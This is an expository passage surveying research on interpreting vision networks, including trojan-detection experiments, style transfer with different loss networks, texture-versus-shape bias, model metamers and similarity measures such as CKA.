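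Colin and colleagues replaced this task with two others, in which people either clicked where they expected a feature to appear in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a layer's activations into many directions, each meant to represent one concept. This reduces the problem of units that respond to mixtures of concepts.

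In a comparison of six vision transformers, the features of a standard classifier were easier to locate than those of four newer general-purpose networks. The classifier scored 86 and the network DINOv2 scored 71, on a scale where chance is 50. Yet people were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, so how understandable an image feels is a poor substitute for testing what people can predict.

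This study can't show whether synthetic images help, because each person saw a MACO image, which uses no style term, together with nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active in them. Any of these could have provided the useful information.

### Finding planted flaws

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether synthetic images can reveal flaws that no available photograph triggers. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to give a chosen wrong answer whenever an image contained a certain trigger, then asked people to identify the trigger from images optimised on the network. They planted 12 of these flaws, called trojans, with four of each of three types.

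| Type of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch added to the image | A smiley emoji produces the answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style transferred to the whole image | The texture of elephant skin produces "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Object already in the photograph | A fork produces "cicada" | 31–43% |

Casper and colleagues compared nine ways of generating images. For each method, 100 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5 percent of the time. Fourier feature visualisation gave no convincing evidence of success. Representing the image by the weights of a small network worked better with the same objective, so the Fourier version may have failed more because of how it represents the image than because of activation maximisation.

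The other successful methods came from research on adversarial examples. Two used an image generator to make patches that cause a chosen error. A third took such patches and searched for natural images that produce similar activations in the network under study, which is close to using a perceptual loss to search a collection of photographs. On average, no single method helped people find the trigger more than half the time. Real flaws may be harder to find, because planted ones tend to create an unusually strong link between trigger and answer.

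None of the methods reliably revealed the style triggers. Casper and colleagues used style transfer to plant them, but the search methods they describe don't include a Gram matrix or any other style term, so the result isn't evidence that style objectives fail at this task. Style objectives might even suit it, because a style trigger changes textures across the whole image and leaves most of the layout in place. A researcher could, for example, search for one set of Gram matrices whose style makes the network give the same wrong answer when transferred to many photographs.

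## What style transfer shows about different networks

Style transfer usually works well with VGG and poorly with newer networks, even though many of them classify images more accurately. Changing the loss network changes the scale of the activations, the patterns that dominate the loss and the gradients that reach the image, so VGG may produce better pictures for reasons that have little to do with how well it represents style.

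*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* mentions two explanations that others had proposed for why style transfer works better with VGG than with other networks. VGG is large, so it may keep information that other networks discard as unnecessary for classification. Other networks also shrink their feature maps more aggressively, which may lose spatial detail. The article adds that checkerboard patterns in the gradients of most modern networks may make the image harder to optimise. Later experiments tested two more explanations, robustness and residual connections.

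### Robust training

Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, suggested that VGG works well because it relies less on non-robust features. These features help a classifier recognise a class, but a barely visible change to the image can alter them. If the style loss matches patterns that people can't see, the result will look wrong to them.

Nakano compared an ordinary ResNet-50, a robust ResNet-50 and VGG-19, tuning the settings for each image and choosing each network's best result by hand. The robust ResNet did far better than the ordinary one and nearly as well as VGG, though its pictures were slightly noisier. Since the two ResNets have the same architecture, robust training must have made the difference.

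This doesn't explain why VGG works without robust training. Nakano cites studies in which VGG was only slightly more robust than ResNet, while AlexNet, which had a reputation for poor style transfer, was more robust than VGG.

In a reply published with Nakano's comment, Ilyas and colleagues report that AlexNet does work if the style loss uses its early layers. They also found that the network used for the content loss hardly mattered, so they measured the robustness of the layers used for the style loss:

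R = (largest change in the layer's activations that a small perturbation can cause) / (distance between the activations of two different images)

Both quantities are averages over many images. If a small perturbation can move the activations by 2, and two photographs are typically 10 apart, R is 0.2. A lower value means a more robust layer.

The first few layers of VGG and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the style loss from a single layer, VGG and AlexNet transferred style only from their earlier layers, while the robust ResNet transferred it even from its last layer. This fits the robustness explanation, but the robust layers in VGG and AlexNet are also the early ones, so the effect could come from depth instead.

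### Residual connections

Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, trace the problem to residual connections, through which each block of a ResNet adds its input to the result of its own calculation. The block then sets negative sums to zero. If a channel has an activation of 4 and the next three blocks each add 1, the activation reaches 7. A block can bring it down only by computing a large negative value, which may force large positive values in other channels. Wang and colleagues found that in networks with residual connections, the largest activations grew with depth, while many other activations were small or zero.

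A few large activations can dominate the style loss because the loss squares the differences between Gram matrix entries. If a painting's Gram matrix has one entry of 100 and nine entries of 1, a 10 percent error in the large entry adds 100 to the loss, while setting all nine small entries to zero adds only 9. Gradient descent therefore mostly matches a few patterns and leaves the rest poorly matched.

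Wang and colleagues tested the explanation by altering networks with random weights. Removing the residual connections from a ResNet-50 greatly improved its style transfer. Using max pooling, simpler blocks and smaller first-layer filters brought the results even closer to VGG's. Putting the residual connections back into this modified network produced the worst pictures of all.

Wang and colleagues found that adding batch normalisation to VGG, or changing its filter sizes, had much less effect. Huang and Gupta had reported much worse style transfer in a VGG with batch normalisation, but the results may not conflict, because Wang and colleagues used random weights for this test.

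For trained networks, Wang and colleagues changed the loss but not the network. They smoothed the activations by applying a softmax across all the activations in a layer, then asked crowd workers which of two pictures more closely resembled the style image. The table shows how often people chose the picture made with smoothing.

| Loss network | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.0% | 84.3% |
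| Wide ResNet | 67.7% | 94.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 65.3% | 89.3% |
| VGG-19 | 51.7% | 55.7% |

People preferred the smoothed ResNet's pictures to the standard VGG's in 66.7 percent of comparisons. They judged only style, so this figure doesn't measure how well the pictures preserved the photograph's content.

The smoothed and unsmoothed versions of the trained ResNet have the same weights, so the network must already have contained usable information about style, and the original loss made poor use of it.

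It's less clear why smoothing helps. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to higher entropy, meaning that the activations are more evenly distributed. But their entropy measure also depends on the scale of the activations. For two activations of 2 and 10, the entropy is less than 1 percent of its maximum. Multiplying both by 0.1 raises it to 89 percent, although one activation is still five times the other.

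They also report that multiplying the activations by a constant below 0.1 worked in their experiments. This can't make the small entries of a Gram matrix more important relative to the large ones, but a factor of 0.1 divides the content loss by 100 and the style loss by 10,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a different balance between the two losses, or from how the optimiser handles smaller numbers.

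### Changing only the image representation

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* used a Fourier basis to improve style transfer with GoogLeNet. The article's code uses Lucid, a library for feature visualisation. The code's objective, called activation difference, takes the mean absolute difference instead of the squared difference. The content loss compares the activations of one layer and has a weight of 100, while the style loss compares the Gram matrices of five layers.

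The demonstration combines a photograph of Big Ben with Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The result was good when the program adjusted the image in the Fourier basis, but adjusting pixels directly produced checkerboard patterns and a much less convincing image, even with the same random transformations. Both runs used the same network and loss, so the poor image can't mean that GoogLeNet lacked the relevant features.

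One pair of pictures can't show how often this remedy works. Comparing the final losses would show whether the pixel version failed to find a good match or found an equally good one that looks worse.

GoogLeNet predates residual connections, so they can't be the only reason that networks other than VGG give poor results. Large entries in the Gram matrix are also less of a problem for Lucid's objective, because it doesn't square the differences. In the earlier example, a 10 percent error in the large entry would add 10 to the total and losing the nine small entries would add 9, so the two would matter about equally. The pixel version still gave a poor picture.

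To reconcile the Fourier result with the robustness explanation, Nakano suggests that random transformations may disrupt non-robust features and so force gradient descent to match more robust ones. But the transformations can't be sufficient, because the pixel version used them too and still gave poor results.

Robust training, smoothing and a Fourier basis each improved the pictures by changing a different part of the procedure. If one network gives worse pictures than another, a researcher should therefore try another loss and another image representation before attributing the difference to the network's features.

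### Style transfer with untrained networks

A good style-transfer picture can be misleading, because a loss network with random weights can also give recognisable results, as Dosovitskiy and Brox found for reconstructions. Style transfer therefore needs the same control, a comparison with a random-weight network.

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) first tried this control in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*. They started from noise and matched the Gram matrices of a texture, without a content loss. The trained VGG gave textures almost indistinguishable from the originals, but a VGG with random weights failed, so they concluded that the learned filters were crucial.

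He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, succeeded with the same architecture. They suspected that Gatys and colleagues had weighted the layers unsuitably in the loss, so they chose loss weights that made every layer's gradient about equally strong at the image. The random network then produced textures nearly as good as those of the trained network, which was slightly better only on neatly arranged patterns. Its style transfer was also comparable.

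For each layer of their network, He and colleagues sampled several sets of random weights and kept the set that best reconstructed a picture of a monkey, so the network was not completely random. Wang and colleagues criticise this selection as unfair, but they also obtained good style transfer from a VGG without it.

*Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) used a single convolutional layer with 1,024 random filters in eight sizes, from 3 to 55 pixels across. The textures often rivalled those from VGG and were sometimes better, particularly for regular patterns such as brick walls, though they varied less between runs. The conference version, *What Does It Take to Generate Natural Textures?* (2017), concludes that good textures do not require depth, pooling or training.

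Gatys and Bethge co-authored the new paper, so its result revises their own earlier conclusion. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues suggest that the optimiser may have stopped too early in the original experiment. They multiplied the loss by 10 million to prevent this.

The optimiser also affected the trained network's results. For some grid patterns, images made with the random single-layer network had a lower VGG style loss than images optimised directly on that loss. Gradient descent had therefore missed better solutions for VGG.

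The random network also distinguished real textures about as clearly as VGG did. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues took ten patches from each of ten textures and measured the distances between their Gram matrices. In both networks, patches from the same texture were closer together than patches from different textures. A Gram matrix of many local filters evidently describes texture well even when the filters are untrained.

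Architecture still matters when the weights are random. Wang and colleagues used a trained VGG to measure how well pictures made with various networks matched the painting's style. This measure favours VGG, as they acknowledge, but the differences between the untrained networks are large.

| Network used to make the picture | Average style loss in VGG | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Trained VGG-19 | 25,000 | 24,000 |
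| Random VGG-19 | 39,000 | 37,000 |
| Trained ResNet-50 | 38,000 | 23,000 |
| Random ResNet-50 | 1,800,000 | 34,000 |

Smoothing removes most of the gap between the trained and random versions of the ResNet. Without it, someone might conclude that most of what the ResNet represents about style came from training.

Good textures, like good reconstructions, are weak evidence of learning. The differences between a trained network and its untrained copy are more informative. When He and colleagues matched activations position by position, photographs reconstructed from every convolutional and pooling layer of a VGG with random weights were recognisable, while reconstructions from the trained VGG's last pooling layer rarely showed even the contours. Training may have made the network discard these details. It may also have made the loss harder to minimise, although doubling the iterations to 4,000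 did not improve the trained network's reconstructions.

### Texture and shape in conflict

Researchers can also use style transfer to make test images and then record how different networks classify them. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. One of these cue-conflict images shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. A person sees a cat, but a ResNet-50 classified it as an Indian elephant.

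Geirhos and colleagues began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 images of textures, from 16 categories such as cats, bottles and cars. All four networks in the test classified every original correctly. Geirhos and colleagues then used the style-transfer method of Gatys and colleagues to combine the originals into 1,280 new images. They showed these to ten people, for a fraction of a second per image, and gave the same images to the networks.

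The table counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised photographs | 81% | 19% |

People and networks both found many of the images hard to recognise, and the percentages leave out answers that matched neither category.

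For the network in the last row, Geirhos and colleagues replaced the style of every ImageNet training photograph with that of a random painting, so texture no longer helped to identify the object. This network had the same architecture as the ordinary ResNet-50, so the ordinary network's preference for texture came from its training data. The test images therefore showed a clear difference between two versions of one architecture, as a probe for comparing networks should.

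It's less clear what the difference means. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) points out that the images seem to contain much more texture than shape, because style transfer fills the background as well as the object. When the background was replaced with white and then gradually restored, the ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion. The preference therefore depends partly on how much texture the image contains.

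### The 2025 challenge

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also object to the textured backgrounds. They add that the supposed textures include colours and pieces of shape, such as chair contours in an image that combines a boat with a chair texture. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

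They object more broadly that choosing texture in a conflict doesn't show that a network depends on texture in ordinary photographs. They therefore removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. Cutting a photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its global shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also disrupts local shape. A bilateral filter smooths the texture while keeping most edges, and conversion to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people classified the same photographs by clicking on category names instead of icons.

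The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
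| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, not texture. The results for the ResNet-50 with basic training support this best. Shuffling the pieces of a 6-by-6 grid leaves the fine texture within each piece intact, so a network that relied only on texture should have performed much better.

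The comparison between columns is less reliable because the treatments differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter left about 52 percent of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18 percent of the shape. A stronger filter might have reduced accuracy further, but it would also have damaged the shape. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces, and modern training methods may have prepared some networks for similar disruptions.

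Part of the dispute is about the word "texture". Geirhos and colleagues count an image of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would count the contours of those bottles as local shape. A network that recognises small parts of objects could therefore be classed as relying on "texture" in the first experiment and on "local shape" in the second.

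### Whose idea of style the test images contain

The texture in a cue-conflict image is whatever the style loss preserves, which depends on the network used to compute the loss. The method of Gatys and colleagues matches Gram matrices in VGG-19, including those of a deep layer. Matching style at that layer can reproduce parts of objects, which may be how pieces of shape got into the supposed textures.

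In a related experiment, Gatys and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the Gram matrices of VGG's last pooling layer. The correct class was among its top five answers for 87.7 percent of test images, compared with 88.6 percent for the full network. As at conv5_1, the Gram matrix has more distinct entries than the layer has activations, so it can retain a great deal about shape as well as texture. The result therefore does not establish that texture alone is nearly enough to classify ImageNet photographs.

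The images may also affect some networks more than others. VGG-16, a close relative of the loss network, classified images by texture more often than any other network in the test. It may really rely more on texture, or the images may contain patterns to which VGG networks are especially sensitive. Geirhos and colleagues used a different style-transfer method for their training photographs so that the results would not depend on a single technique. But Wang and colleagues list that method among those that use a trained VGG, so it doesn't rule out an effect of the loss network.

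A direct test would be to generate images with the same combinations of shape and texture using several loss networks, such as VGG, a robust ResNet and an ordinary ResNet with smoothing, and run the same classifiers on all of them. If VGG-16 classified by texture more often than the other classifiers only when the images were made with VGG, its score in the original experiment would partly reflect how the images were made.

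## Images matched in one network and shown to people and other networks

An image made with one network may affect other networks differently, which complicates cue-conflict tests but can also be useful. A researcher can minimise the feature loss in network A until an image gives nearly the same activations as a reference photograph, then show both images to people or to network B. If their responses to the two images differ, A may be insensitive to a difference that affects those responses.

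This approach uses a perceptual loss directly. Because the loss involves only network A, the optimisation does not favour images that B would treat differently, so it exposes disagreements only indirectly.

### How to make a model metamer

In research on colour vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to a person. Model metamers are the equivalent for a neural network. The method for generating them comes from a 2019 conference paper by Feather, Durango and colleagues. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues later applied it to a wide range of vision and hearing networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023).

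They minimise a normalised version of the feature loss:

Normalised distance = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

Here A is the list of all activations in a layer for the reference, A′ is the same list for the image being optimised, and the bars denote Euclidean length. If the reference activations are (3, 4) and the image's are (3, 3.5), the difference has length 0.5 and the reference has length 5, so the distance is 0.1. Doubling all the activations in both lists leaves the distance at 0.1, which makes it easier to compare between networks than the plain feature loss.

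The optimisation started from noise and ran for 24,000 steps. It used no image prior, because a prior could hide what the network ignores. Noise leaves many rectified units at zero, where the derivative is also zero and gradient descent can't change them. Feather and colleagues therefore set the derivative of the matched layer's rectification to 1. In networks with residual connections, they matched activations only at points where all the branches meet, so that no information could bypass the matched layer.

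A metamer had to meet two conditions before they showed it to anyone:

1. Its activations had to match the reference much better than chance. Feather and colleagues measured the match in three ways, using two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio. They computed the same measures for a million random pairs of training examples, and kept a metamer only if it fell outside this null distribution on all three.
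2. The network had to give the metamer the same label as the reference.

The signal-to-noise ratio is 10 log₁₀(‖A‖² / ‖A − A′‖²), so a normalised distance of 0.1 corresponds to 20 decibels. The first condition is strict because a million random pairs should include about 1,000 pairs of photographs from the same class, given ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Very few metamers met the first condition but failed the second.

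### What people recognised

For the vision experiments, Feather and colleagues chose 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bears, chairs and trucks. A participant saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph. The 12 experiments had 270 participants in total, about 20 in each.

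The hearing experiments used two-second recordings of speech. Participants typed the word they heard in the middle of each one, choosing from 793 words. A total of 120 people took part in six experiments.

The first vision experiment tested AlexNet, VGG-19, two ResNets and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual cortex. Metamers from the early layers looked much like the original photographs, and people recognised them easily. People recognised fewer metamers from deeper layers, and their accuracy for the last layers was close to the 6 percent expected from guessing, compared with roughly 89 percent or more for the original photographs. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise, yet the network that produced them recognised them as well as it did the photographs.

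The two hearing networks gave a similar result, with late-layer metamers that sounded like noise. The problem is therefore not specific to images.

Feather and colleagues then changed the training, the architecture or the optimisation to see whether people would recognise more of the late-layer metamers.

| Change | Effect on people's recognition |
|---|---|
| Larger training datasets | Still poor in the last layers |
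| Self-supervised training, without labels | Better in the middle layers of some networks, but still poor in the last ones |
| Training on stylised photographs | No detectable improvement |
| Training on randomly perturbed images | Much less benefit than adversarial training |
| Training on adversarially perturbed images | Clear improvement, but still worse than for photographs |
| Smoothing before feature maps shrink | Large improvement in the middle layers, little in the last ones |
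| Smoothness penalty on the image | Some improvement, but less than from adversarial training |

The result for stylised photographs is informative because training on them had made a ResNet-50 rely more on shape than on texture, as people do. A network can therefore resemble people more closely on cue-conflict images and still be insensitive to differences that people notice.

The smoothness penalty, which came from Mahendran and Vedaldi, made the metamers of a standard AlexNet easier to recognise but tended to worsen the match. At the highest setting, only 2 of the 400 metamers from the first layer met the two conditions. An image made with a strong prior may therefore be recognisable because the match is poor.

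### Why robustness is not the whole explanation

Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable in every vision network that Feather and colleagues tested, but the most robust networks didn't necessarily have the most recognisable metamers. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the rank correlation between robustness and recognition was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

Two modified versions of AlexNet show this more directly. One smooths its feature maps before shrinking them, and the other begins with fixed filters based on the visual cortex and adds noise to their activations during training. They were about equally robust, but people recognised far more of the metamers from the version with smoothing.

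Smoothing might help because it can preserve differences that are lost when a layer skips positions. Suppose a row of activations alternates between 1 and 0, and the next layer keeps only every other position. It receives 1, 1, 1, just as it would from a row of ones. This effect, called aliasing, makes the network invariant to the difference between fine stripes and a uniform area. If the layer first averages neighbouring positions, the striped row becomes 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and the uniform row stays at 1, 1, 1, so the two rows remain different.

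This kind of invariance has little to do with recognising objects. A metamer can reveal it because the optimisation can add stripes wherever the layer doesn't detect them.

Metamers also distinguished networks that scored similarly on common neuroscience benchmarks, which measure how well a vision network's activations predict the responses of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and how well people recognized the networks' metamers.

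### How well other networks recognise metamers

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to all the other networks that took the same kind of input. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50, but recognised those from robust networks more often.

People and networks tended to have trouble recognising the same metamers. For each layer of each network, Feather and colleagues compared the share of metamers that people recognised with the average share that the other networks recognised. The rank correlation was at least 0.86 for both images (219 layers of vision networks) and sounds (144 layers of hearing networks).

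This suggests that much of what a standard network ignores is specific to that network. If all the networks ignored the same things, they would recognise one another's metamers. The improvement with robust networks suggests that adversarial training removes some of these network-specific invariances.

People might have individual invariances too, but nobody can test this the same way, because the optimisation needs access to the system's internal responses. Feather and colleagues argue that such invariances are at least not inevitable, since changes to training and architecture greatly reduced them in networks.

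### Measuring similarity with CKA

Recognition tests record only a label, so checking whether a matched image also produces the right activations in network B requires a way to compare sets of activations. Many studies use linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a normalised measure that Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks.

Let R and S be two tables of activations with one row for each image and one column for each unit. After subtracting each column's mean,

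CKA = ‖SᵀR‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ × ‖SᵀS‖)

Each entry of SᵀR is the inner product of a unit in one table with a unit in the other. The bars here stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if the units are reordered or all the activations are multiplied by the same number. If each table has only one unit, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation between the two units.

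Two networks can have a high CKA even if they respond to different parts of an image. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) gives the example of eyes and ears, different features that appear together. Suppose network A has a unit for eyes and network B has a unit for ears. Photographs 1 and 2 show animals, and photographs 3 and 4 show vehicles. For each photograph, a researcher makes a new image that matches the photograph's activation in A.

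| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (eyes), photographs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B (ears), photographs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A (eyes), matched images | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B (ears), matched images | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A and B have identical activations on the photographs because the photographs never show eyes without ears. The networks' CKA is therefore 1, even though the networks differ. Matching A's activation determines whether the new image has eyes, but whether it has ears depends on the starting image. In this example, the CKA between B's activations for the photographs and for the matched images is 0.

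### A score for shared invariances

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, turned this comparison into a score:

1. Choose a set of images and match each one's activations in network A, starting from random noise.
2. Pass the original and matched images through network B.
3. Compute the CKA between B's two sets of activations.
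4. Repeat with other sets of images and average the results.

The score is high if B also responds similarly to the matched images and the originals. Nanda and colleagues tested the score on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They matched activations in the layer just before the output.

The table compares their score with ordinary CKA, computed between A's and B's activations for the original images. The last column shows how often the two networks gave a matched image the same label. Networks with the same kind of training differed only in their random starting weights. The ranges cover both choices of A.

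| A, used for matching | B, used for testing | Shared-invariance score | Ordinary CKA | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 0.56–0.61 | 0.97 | 35–52% |
| Robust | Robust | 0.93–0.94 | 0.94 | 89–90% |
| Robust | Standard | 0.51 | 0.54 | 56% |
| Standard | Robust | 0.41 | 0.54 | 14% |

The two standard networks look almost the same under ordinary CKA, but they often disagreed about the matched images. Their score on those images is also a baseline for comparing architectures. A score of 0.6 between two different architectures would not show that architecture matters, because two copies of one architecture can score equally low.

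The score depends on which network the researcher uses for matching. A network that gives the same activations for every image would share all the invariances of any other network, but the reverse would not be true. A high score therefore doesn't mean that B represents images well. In the last two rows, the robust network rarely agreed with the standard one on images matched in the standard network. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the standard network has undesirable invariances that the robust one lacks.

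The score tended to fall in the later layers of standard networks but stayed almost level in robust ones. But robust networks don't always share invariances. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks using three methods that gave similar accuracy and robustness, and most pairs trained by different methods scored only around 0.5. Feather and colleagues also found that a network's robustness alone doesn't determine what it ignores.

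Nanda and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on 5,000 images, then on 10,000, and so on up to 45,000. The score between successive versions rose as the training set grew, then levelled off. A researcher could use the same procedure before and after fine-tuning to check whether a network still ignores the same changes to its input.

All these scores are for typical matched images. When Nanda and colleagues also pushed B's activations away from those of the original, the score fell below 0.1 for every pair in the table, even the two robust networks.

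### Inverted images and the claim that robust networks converge

Matching can also start from another photograph, called the seed, to produce an inverted image. In *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) used inverted images to separate features that usually occur together, such as eyes and ears. They found that networks with different architectures were much less similar than ordinary measures had suggested, but that the similarity increased with robustness. According to Jones's post, making one architecture more robust raised its similarity to every other architecture, however robust the other was.

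If robust networks converge, studying one could reveal much about the rest. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested for this convergence more broadly in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*. They used three image collections instead of only ImageNet, added three similarity measures to CKA, and compared the networks' predictions as well as their activations.

For each target photograph, the researchers chose a random seed image from a different class and adjusted it to minimise the normalised distance between the two images' representations in the layer before the output. They tested each pair of networks on inverted images from both, and compared only networks trained with perturbations of the same size.

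| As robustness increased | Ordinary photographs | Inverted images |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between predictions | Fell | Rose |
| Similarity between activations | Rose on ImageNet, but not consistently on the other two collections | Rose on all three collections |

The predictions for ordinary photographs are hard to reconcile with a strong claim of convergence. On ImageNet, robust networks had activations more similar to one another than standard networks did, but they gave a photograph the same label less often. Measured by CKA, their activations were even slightly more similar for photographs they labelled differently than for those they labelled the same.

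Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the last layer, which turns the activations into class scores. They replaced this layer in the most robust ImageNet networks with a newly trained one, leaving the other weights unchanged. Most pairs then agreed more often than the original robust or standard networks had, even though the new classifiers were less accurate, which would normally reduce agreement.

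Two networks can represent a photograph similarly but give it different labels. A perceptual loss computed before the last layer could miss this difference, so a researcher who wants to explain different predictions should also compare the final outputs.

The rising agreement on inverted images also needs some caution, because some of it may reflect the disappearance of hidden patterns that affect only network A. Inverted images from standard networks looked almost exactly like the seed, as in the experiments of Sabour and colleagues, while those from robust networks contained visible parts of the target, such as a fish's fins. Network B is more likely to recognise visible fins than a hidden pattern that affects only A.

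Inverted images and metamers made from noise aren't interchangeable. Inverted images start with the content of another class, which may survive the optimisation. Noise has no such content, so if a person or another network fails to recognise a metamer, leftover content is less likely to be the reason. Feather and colleagues found that a network's resistance to images like those of Sabour and colleagues did not reliably predict how recognisable its metamers were.

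### Matching several networks at once

If many invariances are peculiar to one network, matching an image to several networks at once should remove some of them. In the example with eyes and ears, an image that matches both networks must have the right eyes and the right ears. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with groups of networks, called ensembles.

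The optimisation started from nearly uniform grey with a little noise, and took ten steps to match the reference in one network before switching to the next. After 40,000 steps, the images were then shown to networks not used in the optimisation, to measure how often these networks gave an image the expected label. The photographs came from the same 16 categories that Feather and colleagues had used.

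| Group | Networks |
|---|---|
| Single convolutional network | VGG-19 |
| Single transformer | ViT-B |
| Convolutional networks | ConvNeXt-B, AlexNet, ResNet-50, ResNet-18 |
| Robust convolutional networks | ConvNeXt-B, AlexNet, ResNet-18 |
| Transformers | DeiT-S, ViT-B, Swin-B, XCiT-S |
| Robust transformers | DeiT-S, ViT-B, Swin-B, XCiT-S |

Lukas and colleagues matched layers at 20, 50 and 80 percent of each network's depth. All six groups produced recognisable images from the early layers. In the late layers, images from the two groups of convolutional networks were still easy for other networks to recognise, while those from single networks deteriorated. They report average recognition rates of 48 percent for early layers, 55 percent for middle layers and 42 percent for late layers. In most of their previous experiments, late-layer images scored below 20 percent.

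The transformers behaved differently. Images matched in the late layers of the standard group looked unnatural, and other networks had trouble recognising them. The robust group's images looked natural, but other networks often mislabelled them. Lukas and colleagues suggest that transformers may preserve overall texture while losing details that convolutional networks need for classification.

The robust convolutional networks had the opposite problem, since their images contained visible checkerboard patterns but were easy for other networks to recognise.

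The comparison may favour convolutional networks. Lukas and colleagues drew their test networks from a collection of 31, only eight of which were transformers. Features shared by convolutional networks would therefore improve the average more than features shared by transformers. Separate averages for each type of test network would show whether this affected the result.

The benefit of using a group is also hard to isolate for convolutional networks, because VGG-19 was not a member of either group. A fairer test would compare images made from the whole group with images made from each member alone. Lukas and colleagues say that convolutional networks produce more "human-like" metamers, but they measured recognition with networks and image-quality scores and did not run an experiment with people.

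A group of networks might be most useful for studying differences when its results are compared with those from a single network. A researcher could generate one image that matches a photograph in A alone and another that matches it in A and several other networks. If B recognises only the second image, the other networks must have constrained something that A left free and B relies on.

### What a failed transfer can mean

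When B doesn't recognise an image matched in A, A may ignore something B uses. But the optimisation may also have failed, or the image may be so unlike B's training data that B's response is weak evidence of how it processes photographs.

The two conditions that Feather and colleagues set guard against a failed optimisation. They also found that small differences in the quality of the match did not predict how well people recognised the metamers. But a metamer that matches well isn't necessarily typical of the network's metamers. Gradient descent may find a network's peculiar invariances more easily in one architecture than in another, even if both have equally many. Feather and colleagues know of no reason to expect this, but say it would be hard to rule out.

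The unfamiliar appearance of the image is harder to deal with. Late-layer metamers often look like noise, and many networks misclassify even ordinary photographs with added noise. The experiments with people help because people usually tolerate noise better than networks do. When people also fail to recognise a metamer, it is probably because the metamer lacks the features they need, not just because noise has confused them.

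Without human participants, a researcher could add noise to ordinary photographs until they differ from the originals as much as the metamers do, as measured by the activations of an early layer in a third network. If B recognises the noisy photographs but not the metamers, noise alone is a less convincing explanation for the failure. The researcher could also test a second copy of A, trained from different starting weights. If the copy fails as often as B does, the metamers probably reflect a peculiarity of A's original weights rather than a difference between A and B.

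The result also depends on what counts as recognition. B might label an image correctly even though its activations differ from those for the reference. For example, if a network represents an object's identity and pose separately but uses only the identity to choose a label, two images of the same object in different poses would have different activations but the same label. Similarly, Feather and colleagues asked people to name the object because people can easily tell two images apart while agreeing on what both show.

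A successful transfer proves little by itself. If a network returned its input unchanged, the only image with matching activations would be the original photograph. People would recognise it, so the network would pass the test even though it could not identify any objects. Early layers pass for much the same reason.

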